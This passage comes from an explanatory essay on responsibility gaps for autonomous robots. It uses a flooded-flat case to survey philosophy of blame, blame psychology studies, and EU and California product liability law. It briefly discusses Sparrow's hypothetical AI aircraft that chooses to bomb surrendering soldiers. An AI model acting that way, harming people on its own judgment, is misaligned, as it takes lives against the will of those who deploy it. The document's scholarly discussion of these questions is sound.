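5. Some of its harmful actions are therefore beyond the control of both maker and operator, and it would be unjust to blame either.
6. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

In one of Matthias's examples, an advanced version of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, tries different ways of walking, learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents who switched it on, or nobody is responsible.

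Whether it is fair to blame someone for a harm depends largely on how precisely they must have been able to predict it. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out errors. But people regularly blame one another for taking statistical risks. Drivers who speed past a school are not excused because they cannot predict which child will step into the road. Similarly, engineers who let a robot dog change its own gait might not predict that it would gallop, but they could foresee that it might speed up near a child, and could limit its speed.

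Matthias allows for some of this in a footnote, accepting that the maker of a self-adjusting lift might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers. He distinguishes this from responsibility for one particular error, though responsibility for the sale may matter more to someone with a wet ceiling.

The argument also fits the tap case badly. The robot skipped the step because of a retry rule that engineers had released the night before, not because of anything it had learned in the kitchen. If version 5.1 had been a retrained network with no separate rule, the engineers could not have read the new behaviour in its code, but they could still have tested the robot by dropping a can into a sink and watching what it did. The claim that society cannot do without such machines is also more convincing for Matthias's example of planetary exploration than for watering houseplants.

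The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias's claim as a matter of degree: the less people can control or intervene in a machine's behaviour, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible. This version is easier to accept, and it allows partial blame.

### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (*Killer Robots*, 2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and might have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects them all.

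The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. A weapon that learns may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer who sends the weapon into battle is like one who orders long-range artillery fire knowing that some shells may land off target. Sparrow thinks it is fair to blame the officer as long as the weapon is merely unpredictable, but that this becomes less fair the more the weapon really chooses its own targets.

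The remaining candidate for blame is the machine, which people could blame only if they could imagine punishing it. Sparrow argues that punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that others find morally compelling. No existing or planned machine had that capacity, and Sparrow doubted that any ever would. The closest human comparison is a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's full control but too young to be fully responsible.

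Sparrow concludes that it would be unethical to use autonomous weapons, because a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. That requirement does not apply to housework, since it is acceptable to own a dishwasher even though some leaks are nobody's fault.

The earlier steps apply only in part to the plant-watering robot. Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 raised no new problem, since their users could be held responsible for them as they would be for artillery. The robot is closer to those weapons than to the imagined aircraft, because it did not choose its own purpose. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* similarly notes that the gap is only as credible as the robot's autonomy. It discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's definition of strong autonomy as the capacity to act for reasons internal to the robot and in light of its own experience.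 A robot that skips a step because it was updated to do so falls well short of that definition.

### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias and Sparrow described only one kind of gap, and that machines can create three others.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it would be fair to blame | The owner and every engineer have a good excuse |
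| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain their part in what happened | Neither the owner nor the maker's staff can tell the neighbour why the robot moved on |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A council runs the robots in its flats, and a private contractor keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | No engineer thinks it is their job to ask what happens to open taps |

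Blame can be hard to assign even when the machine does not learn. Large organisations have long produced harm that no single member could have prevented, which political theorists call the *problem of many hands*. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci show how automation adds to the number of people and organisations involved. One automated car may involve a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and several agencies that set standards, manage traffic and license drivers. A home robot can involve a maker, a supplier of its AI model, a company that employs remote operators, and an owner, each of whom may reasonably have relied on the others.

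A good event log can help close the moral accountability gap, because the maker can use it to explain to the neighbour what the robot did. But if everyone acted reasonably, the log doesn't make anyone culpable. The active responsibility gap opens before any harm occurs, and it probably explains the flood best. Any engineer whose job included dealing with open taps could have thought of having the robot close the tap before skipping a step.

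Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about culpability gaps partly because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful. Victims may also be left with anger and no legitimate target for it.

### The wish to punish

Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that when an agent causes harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for culprits among the robots, their makers and their programmers. If none of these deserves punishment, people will still want to punish someone but will have no appropriate target.

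Danaher supports the psychological part of the argument with several lines of research. People readily see events as the work of an agent. They punish those who break a group's norms, even when doing so leaves them worse off. They also tend to match the punishment to what they think the wrongdoer deserves, even if they say they care more about deterrence.

This gap is harder to close than a gap in compensation, because an insurance fund can pay to repair a ceiling, but nobody can deserve punishment on someone else's behalf. Danaher also holds that the culprit must have intended the harm, been recklessly indifferent to it, or been grossly negligent, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. In a large team of programmers, whatever blame remains may be spread so thinly that no one's share matches the seriousness of the harm.

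Someone who believes in deserved punishment need not be troubled when nobody is to blame, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this but thinks the unmet desire to punish is still dangerous, since people may turn on a scapegoat. The danger is small for a wet ceiling, because few neighbours would want anyone imprisoned for it. It would be greater if a robot left a hob on and someone died in the fire.

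### Blame for sending the robot

The most direct reply to Matthias is that people can be to blame for handing over a task even if they couldn't control it afterwards. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but chose to drink before driving. Similarly, an owner who schedules a risky chore for when the flat is empty makes that choice in advance, with time to think about it.

This works only if the risk was foreseeable when the owner made the choice. The law already has categories for such choices in recklessness (ignoring a known risk) and negligence (failing to take reasonable care). *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference paper on how people assign blame, cites Köhler, Roughley and Sauer as arguing that these standards cover the vast majority of supposed gaps.

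A machine's unpredictability is a weaker excuse for the person who delegates to it than Matthias suggests. The philosopher Sven Nyholm points out that someone who uses a machine is responsible for the harm it does if they knew it was dangerous and unpredictable. His own reply to Sparrow is that robots rarely act independently. He compares a robot to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because the adult started the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary. A robot likewise pursues goals that people set, and other people can stop it or change its software.

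Nyholm thinks the difficult question is which of these people is most responsible. The answer depends on who supervises the robot, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best monitor it, and who understands roughly how it works. In the tap case, the owner chose the goal, but the maker chose the means, received the data, understood the software and could change it. The maker is therefore the answer to most of Nyholm's questions.

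The owner's absence weakens the comparison somewhat, because the adult in the bank is watching the child and nobody was watching the robot. Its supervisors could have stepped in had they known. Nyholm also accepts that there might be a real gap in responsibility if people could no longer stop or update a robot.

Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that military commanders can be responsible for unjustified harm done by an autonomous weapon because they are in command. He rejects the assumption, which the case for a gap relies on, that commanders have no control over whether the weapon does such harm. Commanders can influence what a weapon does without steering it, by deciding whether, where and under what orders to use it. An owner has similar authority over a robot's schedule, but much less information. Officers receive training and intelligence reports, while the owner in the tap case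 did not know that the retry rule had changed.

Danaher considers applying command responsibility to companies, so that senior managers would answer for the robots they release. If everyone knew the rule beforehand, it would be fairer to blame those managers, and they would have a reason to be cautious. But Danaher warns that such rules can clash with people's intuitions.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. A robot maker's chief executive could do the same. The neighbour would then have someone to write to, but blaming the executive might still be unfair, just as a team captain can accept criticism for a defeat despite having played well.

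An owner who delegates a task to a robot does not accept everything it might do. Haklidir describes a *consent gap*, in which no identifiable consent authorises the specific thing a robot does. In the tap case, the owner agreed to have the plants watered, but nobody agreed to leave the tap running. The owner can still be to blame for failing to consider the risk, but not in the way they would be if they had ordered the flood.

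### Whether a gap would matter

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. People hold one another responsible in many ways, such as demanding an explanation, criticising someone's character or imposing a penalty, and Tigard thinks these practices are flexible enough to include machines. The neighbour can demand an explanation from the maker, and the maker can correct the robot or withdraw it. These responses give people much of what they want after an accident, but they do less for someone who wants a wrongdoer to feel remorse, because correcting a robot does not make it feel any.

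Peter Königs argues that people who worry about responsibility gaps need to explain more clearly when a gap arises and why it would be bad. The usual objections to gaps are that they have harmful consequences, such as weaker incentives to be careful, or that they violate the rules of just war. Königs finds neither convincing. Only the consequences are relevant in a home, and the law can deal with some of them by making someone pay compensation without proof of fault.

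According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller accept that some harm will be nobody's fault. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. Simpson and Müller would likewise allow autonomous machines, provided that the machines reduce the overall risk, the risk to each person is as small as possible, and the failure rate is as low as technology allows.

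Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that this standard leaves too much to engineers. Experts may believe they did everything reasonable when an informed outsider would disagree, and courts in medical negligence cases have become less willing to rely on professional opinion alone. The objection is strong for home robots. A maker might consider one flood per 10,000 robots a year an excellent record, while downstairs neighbors, who gain nothing from the robot, might want every robot to have a leak sensor.

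In later work, Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are even welcome because, in Haklidir's summary, they relieve people of the burden of tragic choices. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will do something terrible whichever patient gets it, and might reasonably be glad to leave the choice to a machine. The argument does not apply to the kitchen, where nobody had to choose between the plants and the ceiling because closing the tap would have harmed neither.

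### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would rather prevent responsibility gaps than argue about them afterwards. They build on an account of *meaningful human control* that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018. The term came from debates about autonomous weapons, where it often suggested that a person directly controlled the firing. Under the 2018 account, a person can have meaningful control without steering the machine or even watching it, as long as two conditions hold.

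*Tracking* requires the whole system, including its people and organisations, to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts in its environment. *Tracing* requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system understands what the system can and cannot do. That person must also recognise that others may fairly hold them responsible for its behaviour, and be able to meet that responsibility.

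An unattended run can meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a self-driving car in a dedicated lane, with signs it can read and fairly predictable traffic. They are more doubtful about battlefields, and about systems that reprogram themselves in ways that may no longer reflect what people want. A robot vacuuming a closed room is similar to the self-driving car.

The tap robot failed the tracking condition because it responded only to the instruction to get through its chores, and not to the obvious reason the owner and the neighbour had to want the tap closed. The tracing condition is harder to assess. The owner did not know about the new retry rule, so the best candidate is whoever approved the update. If that person understood that the robot might skip a step with water running, and knew that they would have to answer for it, the condition is met and there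 is someone to blame. If nobody at the maker had that understanding, the condition is not met.

Someone may still be to blame when tracing fails. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company's manager is to blame for putting a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody could predict its behaviour well enough. By the same reasoning, a robot maker's manager could be to blame for releasing an update without making sure that somebody understood its effects.

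The account is less helpful when people's reasons conflict. An owner may want the robot to finish quickly, while the neighbour wants it to check the sink every time. Both reasons seem relevant. The tracking condition requires the designers to consider the neighbour, but it does not settle how the robot should weigh the two reasons.

### Three versions of the tap case

The case as first told leaves open what people knew. Filling in those facts in different ways changes who is to blame.

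**The owner ignored warnings.** Suppose the robot had left the tap running twice in the previous month, and each time the owner dismissed the message "Kitchen tap open for 40 minutes" and kept the schedule. The owner knew about the danger and could have cancelled the chore in seconds. Being at work on Wednesday is no defence, because the owner chose to leave the robot alone with the tap after two warnings, which was reckless. The maker may share the blame if it received the same reports and did nothing. The owner would be less to blame if the two warnings had arrived among 300 trivial ones.

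**The maker knew of the fault.** Suppose a tester had seen version 5.1 skip a step with water running, and a manager released it anyway to meet a deadline. The owner is now close to blameless. The problem of many hands appears inside the company, because the tester reported the fault, the manager approved the release, and a colleague who could have stopped it never read the report. But there is no responsibility gap, because the manager knew enough and had enough control to be blamed. The tester probably did not have the authority to stop the release.

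Sparrow's point about disclosed limitations applies here too. If the maker had clearly told owners not to let the robot use taps until the next update, an owner who let it use them anyway would take on much of the blame. A warning near the bottom of the release notes would shift very little of the blame to the owner.

**Nobody could have known.** This version is hard to construct, because even if nobody predicted that the can would slip at 10:08, anyone who designs a robot to fill cans can foresee that one will eventually fall into a sink. Suppose instead that the maker had tested the robot by dropping thousands of cans into sinks, and the robot had closed the tap every time. The maker had also fitted a leak sensor, which had passed its latest test. On Wednesday the robot's vision model, which had adapted to the light in that kitchen, mistook an open tap for a closed one, and the sensor failed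 the same morning.

Here Matthias is right that it would be unfair to blame anyone. But the neighbour is much like someone whose ceiling is ruined when a pipe in good condition bursts without warning. The neighbour has lost money and deserves an explanation, but it is not obvious that having no one to blame is a further harm.

The original case falls between the second and third versions. Nothing shows that anyone at the maker knew about the fault, but closing a tap before skipping a step is an easy and obvious precaution. Unless the maker has test records that show otherwise, its engineers or their managers were probably negligent. If that negligence was ordinary and not gross, they deserve criticism but not punishment by Danaher's standard.

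### Whom people blame

Psychologists have studied whom people actually blame when a machine is involved. Danaher reports that in a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy and assigned less blame when it explained what it was trying to do. A 2004 study by Hinds and colleagues found that people held robots less responsible the less human they looked.

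A robot's explanations and looks should not affect whether it deserves blame. Danaher warns that a company could protect itself by selling humanlike robots that explain little, so that people blame the robots instead. Makers of home humanoids have other reasons for the human shape, but they might still benefit if people blame the robot.

Participants in a study by Furlough and colleagues (2021) read about failures by teams of people and robots, then divided the blame among the human, the robot and the circumstances. Humans generally received the most blame. An autonomous robot received almost as much as the human, while a robot without autonomy received almost as little as the circumstances.

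Awad and colleagues (2020) found a different result for cars. They described crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

More recent work suggests that people assign blame mainly by looking for a broken rule. In two studies reported in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that participants blamed agents that violated a norm more than agents that followed it, and that the difference was similar for humans and machines. In a third study, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. A maker could therefore reduce its robot's share of the blame by drawing attention to the owner's unread alert.

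People may also judge robots and humans by different rules. Earlier American studies found that people blame a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, reports two experiments comparing Japanese and American judgments, which it describes as parallel. The tap robot also did harm by failing to act, but acting would not have meant sacrificing anyone, so these dilemmas are a weak guide to how people would judge it.

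*In the loop, out of sync* is the study closest to the question of the owner's absence. It reports two experiments with a total of 780 participants. The participants read about an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, and the patient then died. They rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

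In the first experiment, 260 participants read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to approve each decision (in the loop), could intervene when necessary (on the loop), or had no role once the system was running (out of the loop). The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions.

| Who was rated | In or on the loop compared with out of it | Tracking and tracing met or not |
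|---|---|---|
| AI system | Practically no difference | No significant effect |
| Nurse | *d* above 1.39 | No significant effect |
| IT staff | *d* above 0.73 | η² = 0.021 |
| Hospital board | *d* above 0.73 | η² = 0.034 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' average ratings, measured in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.39 means that a random member of the group with the higher average would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 84% of the time. This very large effect most likely means that people held the nurse far less responsible when the system ran without a nurse. The system's rating hardly changed, so responsibility did not shift from the nurse to the system, whereas it did shift to the autonomous robots in the study by Furlough and colleagues.

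When the system failed the tracking and tracing conditions, blame shifted towards the IT staff and the board. *In the loop, out of sync* calls these effects pronounced, but they are fairly small by the usual standards, with partial eta squared (η²) values of 2% and 3%. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once the study's other factors are set aside.

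Participants barely distinguished between a nurse who approved each decision and one who could only step in. Regulators and scholars consider the distinction important, and operators of robot fleets depend on it because one person can watch many more robots than they can approve actions for.

In all these studies, people judged short stories about strangers. None of the studies involved an owner who had gone out and left a robot working, and people may judge less calmly when water is coming through their own ceiling.

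### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and the blamed person similarly protects the system's reputation.

A common example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors charged the operator in the driver's seat and not the company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute the crash to a technical failure in the car's sensing system, and criticise the legal process for relying on a narrow idea of control that focused on the operator. However, police concluded that the operator had been streaming a television show and could have avoided the crash by watching the road. The operator had some control, but the job was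 to wait for a rare failure, which people do badly.

The experiments support part of Elish's idea. Awad and colleagues found that people blame the machine less than the human when both make mistakes. In the hospital study, participants blamed a nurse who could only intervene about as much as one who had approved the decision. They also blamed the nurse just as much when the system failed the tracking and tracing conditions, although such a failure can mean nobody involved properly understood the system.

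But the same design failures also increased the blame on the IT staff and the board, whom a perfect crumple zone would have shielded. Meier and colleagues' results also suggest that blame can shift in either direction, so clear evidence that the machine broke a rule should reduce the blame on the human. A crumple zone may therefore arise less from a general bias against humans than from what the public hears first. An operator's mistake is easy to describe on the day of the accident, but investigators may take weeks to find a faulty retry rule.

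In a home, the remote operator is the person most at risk of unfair blame. Suppose the robot had called for help at 10:08 with the message "watering failed", and an operator with four other calls waiting had told it to carry on. The log would record that a named person approved the decision that flooded the flat below. Most people would probably blame that operator, who had only a few seconds to decide, one camera view of the wrong part of the kitchen and no way of knowing that the tap was open. To judge the operator fairly, the neighbour would also need to see what was on the operator's screen.

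## Who pays for the damage

A court can order someone to pay for the damage to the neighbour's ceiling without deciding that anyone deserves blame. What the neighbour has to prove depends on whom they sue and on what grounds.

| Claim | What the neighbour must prove | Difficulty in the tap case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the owner | The owner was careless, and this caused the damage | The owner did nothing obviously careless |
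| Negligence by the maker | The maker designed, tested or released software 5.1 carelessly | Most of the evidence is inside the company |
| An employee's negligence, against the employer | A remote operator made a careless mistake at work | Nobody called an operator |
| A defective product, against the maker | The robot was defective, and the defect caused the damage | The maker may deny that skipping the step was a defect |

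The neighbour can bring several of these claims at once.

### The owner's negligence

American lawyers still learn a test for negligence from a case about an unattended barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and began to leak. Tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand held that its owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours and had to bear part of the loss. On Hand's test, it is careless to omit a precaution if

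*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose a robot filling a can in an empty flat has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a $10,000 flood, an expected loss of $50 a year. A $300 valve that shuts off the water when it detects a leak would cost $30 a year if it lasted ten years, so buying one is justified under the test. Moving the chore to an evening when the owner is home would cost even less.

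However, the owner could not have known that the chance was 1 in 200. A maker with 10,000 such robots in use could expect 50 floods and $500,000 of damage a year, and could learn this from its own records. If making the robot close the tap before skipping a step would cost $20,000 in engineers' time, the maker's omission is much harder to excuse than the owner's.

The neighbour could claim that the owner was careless in scheduling the chore, maintaining the robot or responding to the alert. A claim based on the schedule would be weak if the maker sold the robot for unattended chores and the owner knew of no problem, but strong if the owner had already dismissed two messages about a running tap.

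Poor maintenance might mean worn grips, a dirty camera or a safety update that the owner refused to install. Nothing in the tap case suggests any of these, and the robot was running the latest software.

The slow response looks worse, but the neighbour also has to prove that a quicker one would have prevented some of the damage. That is doubtful, because the alert did not mention water. If the alert had mentioned water, an owner who had silenced the phone would have a much weaker defence.

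Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. This would apply to both a robot's owner and its maker, though they could still argue that they took reasonable care or that their conduct made no difference.

### Employees and animals

An employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a human cleaner had left the tap running, the neighbour could have claimed from the cleaning company. The same rule would make the owner pay for the robot's damage if the robot could be treated as the owner's employee.

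An employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits, but a robot has no legal duties to breach and so cannot commit a wrong. This is one obstacle to applying the same rule to robots. A court could overcome it by asking whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless. Someone who dropped a can into a sink and walked off with the tap running surely would have been careless.

It is harder to say who controls the robot. An employer chooses, trains and instructs the staff. The owner chose the robot and gave it a schedule, but the maker trained it and changed its behaviour on Tuesday night. A household that hires a cleaning firm is usually not liable for the carelessness of the firm's staff. The robot resembles those staff in some ways, so by this comparison the maker could be liable instead of the owner.

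If a human operator had carelessly told the robot to carry on, the operator's employer would normally have to pay, and no analogy is needed to reach that result. This can vary between countries, since German law lets an employer avoid this kind of liability by proving that it selected and supervised the employee carefully.

The law on animals suits a robot's unpredictability better. Someone who keeps an animal benefits from it and exposes other people to a risk. This helps to justify making dog owners liable for bites even when they are not at fault, as California does. Under an older common-law rule, the keeper of a domestic animal is liable without fault only if they knew that animal was dangerous.

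The older rule for dog bites would work badly for robots. One dog's bite is little evidence about other dogs, but one flood caused by a robot may reveal a fault in every robot running the same software. The maker is likely to hear about the flood, while an owner in another city is not. The maker can also change a robot's behavior overnight after selling it, which a breeder cannot do with a dog's temperament.

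French law has a broader rule that doesn't depend on comparing robots to animals. Whoever has the use, direction and control of a thing must generally pay for the damage it does, even without fault. The neighbour of a flat in Lyon could use this rule to claim against the owner. The owner might reply that the maker controlled the robot, because French courts have sometimes separated responsibility for a thing's internal structure from responsibility for how someone uses it. These responsibilities are difficult to separate when a company changes the robot's behaviour remotely.

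### The maker's liability in the EU

The neighbour's best claim is probably against the maker. *Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. In the EU, the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

The Directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December, the date given in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The law firm Reed Smith's briefing *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction changed this to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. The new rules therefore cover only robots first sold on or after 9 December.

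The 1985 rules still apply to older robots. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), those rules left it disputable whether software was a product, and claimants paid for the first €500 of property damage themselves.

An update can bring an older robot under the new rules. The Directive treats a product as essentially new after a *substantial modification*, including one made through software. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. The new retry rule may have increased the risk at the sink, but the maker could argue that the robot still did the same chores and that the first risk assessment had allowed for such changes.

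#### Software and updates

Software is a product under the Directive whether it runs on the robot or on a remote server. A company that supplies the robot's AI model therefore counts as a manufacturer. If a defect in its model makes the robot defective, the neighbour can claim the full amount from either that company or the robot's maker, and the two can then divide the cost between themselves. If the robot's maker is outside the EU, the neighbour can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A shop becomes liable if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the neighbour's request.

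A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. This defence does not cover defects in software or updates within the manufacturer's control, which lasts for as long as it can supply updates. Showing that the robot left the factory with version 5.0 and that version 5.1 caused the flood would therefore not help the manufacturer.

The same exception covers a *related service*, a digital service that the product needs for at least one of its functions. The server that sends alerts could qualify. Internet access does not, but a robot that becomes unsafe when its connection fails may itself be defective.

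A maker can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. It is not liable on this basis if it supplied the update and the owner did not install it.

#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's design, instructions and foreseeable use, including foreseeable misuse by inattentive people. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Release notes that tell owners to supervise the robot near taps would therefore not be enough to protect the maker.

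The neighbour would argue that anyone would expect a robot sold for watering plants to turn off the tap. Proving that version 5.0 handled the sink better would not be enough, because under the Directive a better version, whether earlier or later, does not by itself make a product defective.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn after the sale. If the maker designed the product so that it can develop unexpected behaviour, the maker remains liable for harm from that behaviour. Matthias's example of the galloping robot dog would be a fairly ordinary product liability case. The child's family could receive compensation even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame.

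The maker has a *development risk defence* if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the maker controlled the product. It does not matter what the maker's own engineers knew. The defence would fail in the tap case because a can falling into a sink is easy to test. Member states may restrict the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

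The owner's slow response would not reduce what the maker owes the neighbour, because the Directive does not allow a reduction for a third party's conduct. The maker could try to recover part of the money from the owner under national law. A court could reduce the payment if the neighbour was at fault, for example by noticing the leak at 10:15 and telling nobody until 11:00.

#### Losses that the Directive covers

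Only people can be injured parties under the Directive, so a housing company that owned the ceiling would need a different legal basis for its claim. The Directive also does not cover some of the losses that people suffer.

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The neighbour's own ceiling and furniture | Yes |
| A laptop used for work and leisure | Yes |
| Work files on that laptop | No |
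| Family photographs on it | Yes, unless the neighbour can restore them free of charge |
| Equipment that a dentist uses only for work | No |
| The robot owner's floor | Yes |
| The robot itself | No |
| Distress | If it is medically recognised harm, or if national law compensates distress resulting from covered damage |
| A leak of the robot's video, with no other damage | No |

A dentist downstairs could still sue for negligence, and the robot's owner might have a warranty claim for the robot. Claimants have three years to bring a claim from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on sale, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

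### If the log is missing

The neighbour normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. The Directive makes this easier when the maker has most of the evidence. In the tap case, the claim might proceed as follows:

1. The neighbour gives the court enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as photographs of the ceiling, the owner's account and the alert from 10:09.
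2. At the neighbour's request, the court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and take account of trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present technical data in an understandable form, which might mean explaining what each decision code means.
3. If the maker produces the log, the neighbour can use the entry from 10:08:09 to show that the robot skipped the step with the tap open.
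4. If the maker has the log but disobeys the order, the court must presume that the robot was defective.
5. Because water damage is typical of a robot that leaves taps running, the court would then also presume that the defect caused the damage.
6. The maker can try to disprove both presumptions, though it may struggle without the log.

The result depends on why the log is missing.

| Reason | Effect on the claim |
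|---|---|
| The maker has the log and refuses to disclose it | The court presumes a defect |
| The law required the robot to be able to keep a log, but it could not | The court presumes a defect if the requirement was meant to protect against this kind of damage |
| The law did not require a log, and the robot kept none | The missing log does not by itself create a presumption |
| The flood destroyed the only copy | The maker has nothing to disclose, so the missing log does not by itself create a presumption |
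| The maker deleted the log before anyone sued | The effect may depend on national rules about destroyed evidence |

Suppose the robot never kept a log and no law required one. The maker suggests that the owner left the tap running before going to work. The 10:07:20 measurement in the invented log would have disproved this by showing that the robot turned the handle. Without that measurement, the neighbour has only the owner's word, and the owner has a reason to blame the robot.

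The neighbour can obtain a presumption in two other ways. One is to show an obvious malfunction during ordinary use. The European Parliament and Council give the example of an exploding glass bottle. A robot that walks away from a running tap might qualify, but the neighbour must first show that the robot opened it.

The other rule applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The neighbour then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that a defect made the robot leave the tap running. In a country that normally requires a high degree of probability, the neighbour would lose, but could win if the court accepted that proof was excessively difficult.

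These rules give makers a reason not to keep logs, because a maker that hides a log faces a presumption of defect, while one that never kept a log may not. The recording duties in EU law could remove this incentive, but they may not cover household robots.

### The same claim in California

California has had strict product liability since *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which a man was injured by a power tool his wife had given him. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the state's Supreme Court extended this protection to bystanders, so the neighbour need not have bought the robot to qualify.

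*Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) gives the neighbour two ways to prove a design defect. The neighbour can show that the robot was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or the neighbour can show that the design caused the harm, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The time saved by moving on to the next chore is a small benefit compared with the risk of a flood.

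| Issue | EU Directive | California |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of carelessness | Not needed | Not needed for strict product liability |
| Updates after the sale | The maker is liable for defects in updates it controls | Less settled, though the neighbour can also allege negligence |
| Access to the log | A court order, once the claim is plausible | Broad exchange of evidence before trial |
| Hidden or destroyed log | The court presumes a defect if the maker disobeys a disclosure order | Jurors may infer that evidence a party deliberately hid or destroyed would have hurt that party's case |
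| Property used only for business | Excluded | A bystander's business can generally claim |

On these facts, the neighbour would have a good case in either the EU or California. The EU rules are clearer about Tuesday's update and stricter on a maker that withholds the log. California's rules would be better for a dentist whose surgery was flooded.

### Which countries have adopted the Directive

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many EU countries are late. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July 2026. Another 12 had draft laws and seven had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

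Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky reports that its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria had a draft, but by 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament. Reed Smith expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to adopt their laws in the autumn. Rossi and Morales, in *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, thought delays were realistic in France and Spain, which have often been late.

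If the country has missed the deadline, the neighbour cannot enforce the Directive directly against the maker, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. National courts must interpret existing law to fit the Directive as far as they can. If that fails, the neighbour may have a claim against the state for the loss caused by its delay, but this is a slow way to get compensation.

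### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue for negligence. Claimants would still have had to prove that a user or developer was at fault, but not always that the fault caused what the AI system did. A court could have presumed that link if it was reasonably likely and the system's output, or failure to produce one, had caused the damage. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems.

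The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have done little for the neighbour's claim against the owner. Its presumption of causality would have applied to people using AI privately only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. An owner who followed the maker's instructions would probably have escaped it. The directive's disclosure rules might not have helped either, since they covered only high-risk systems and a home robot may not count as one.

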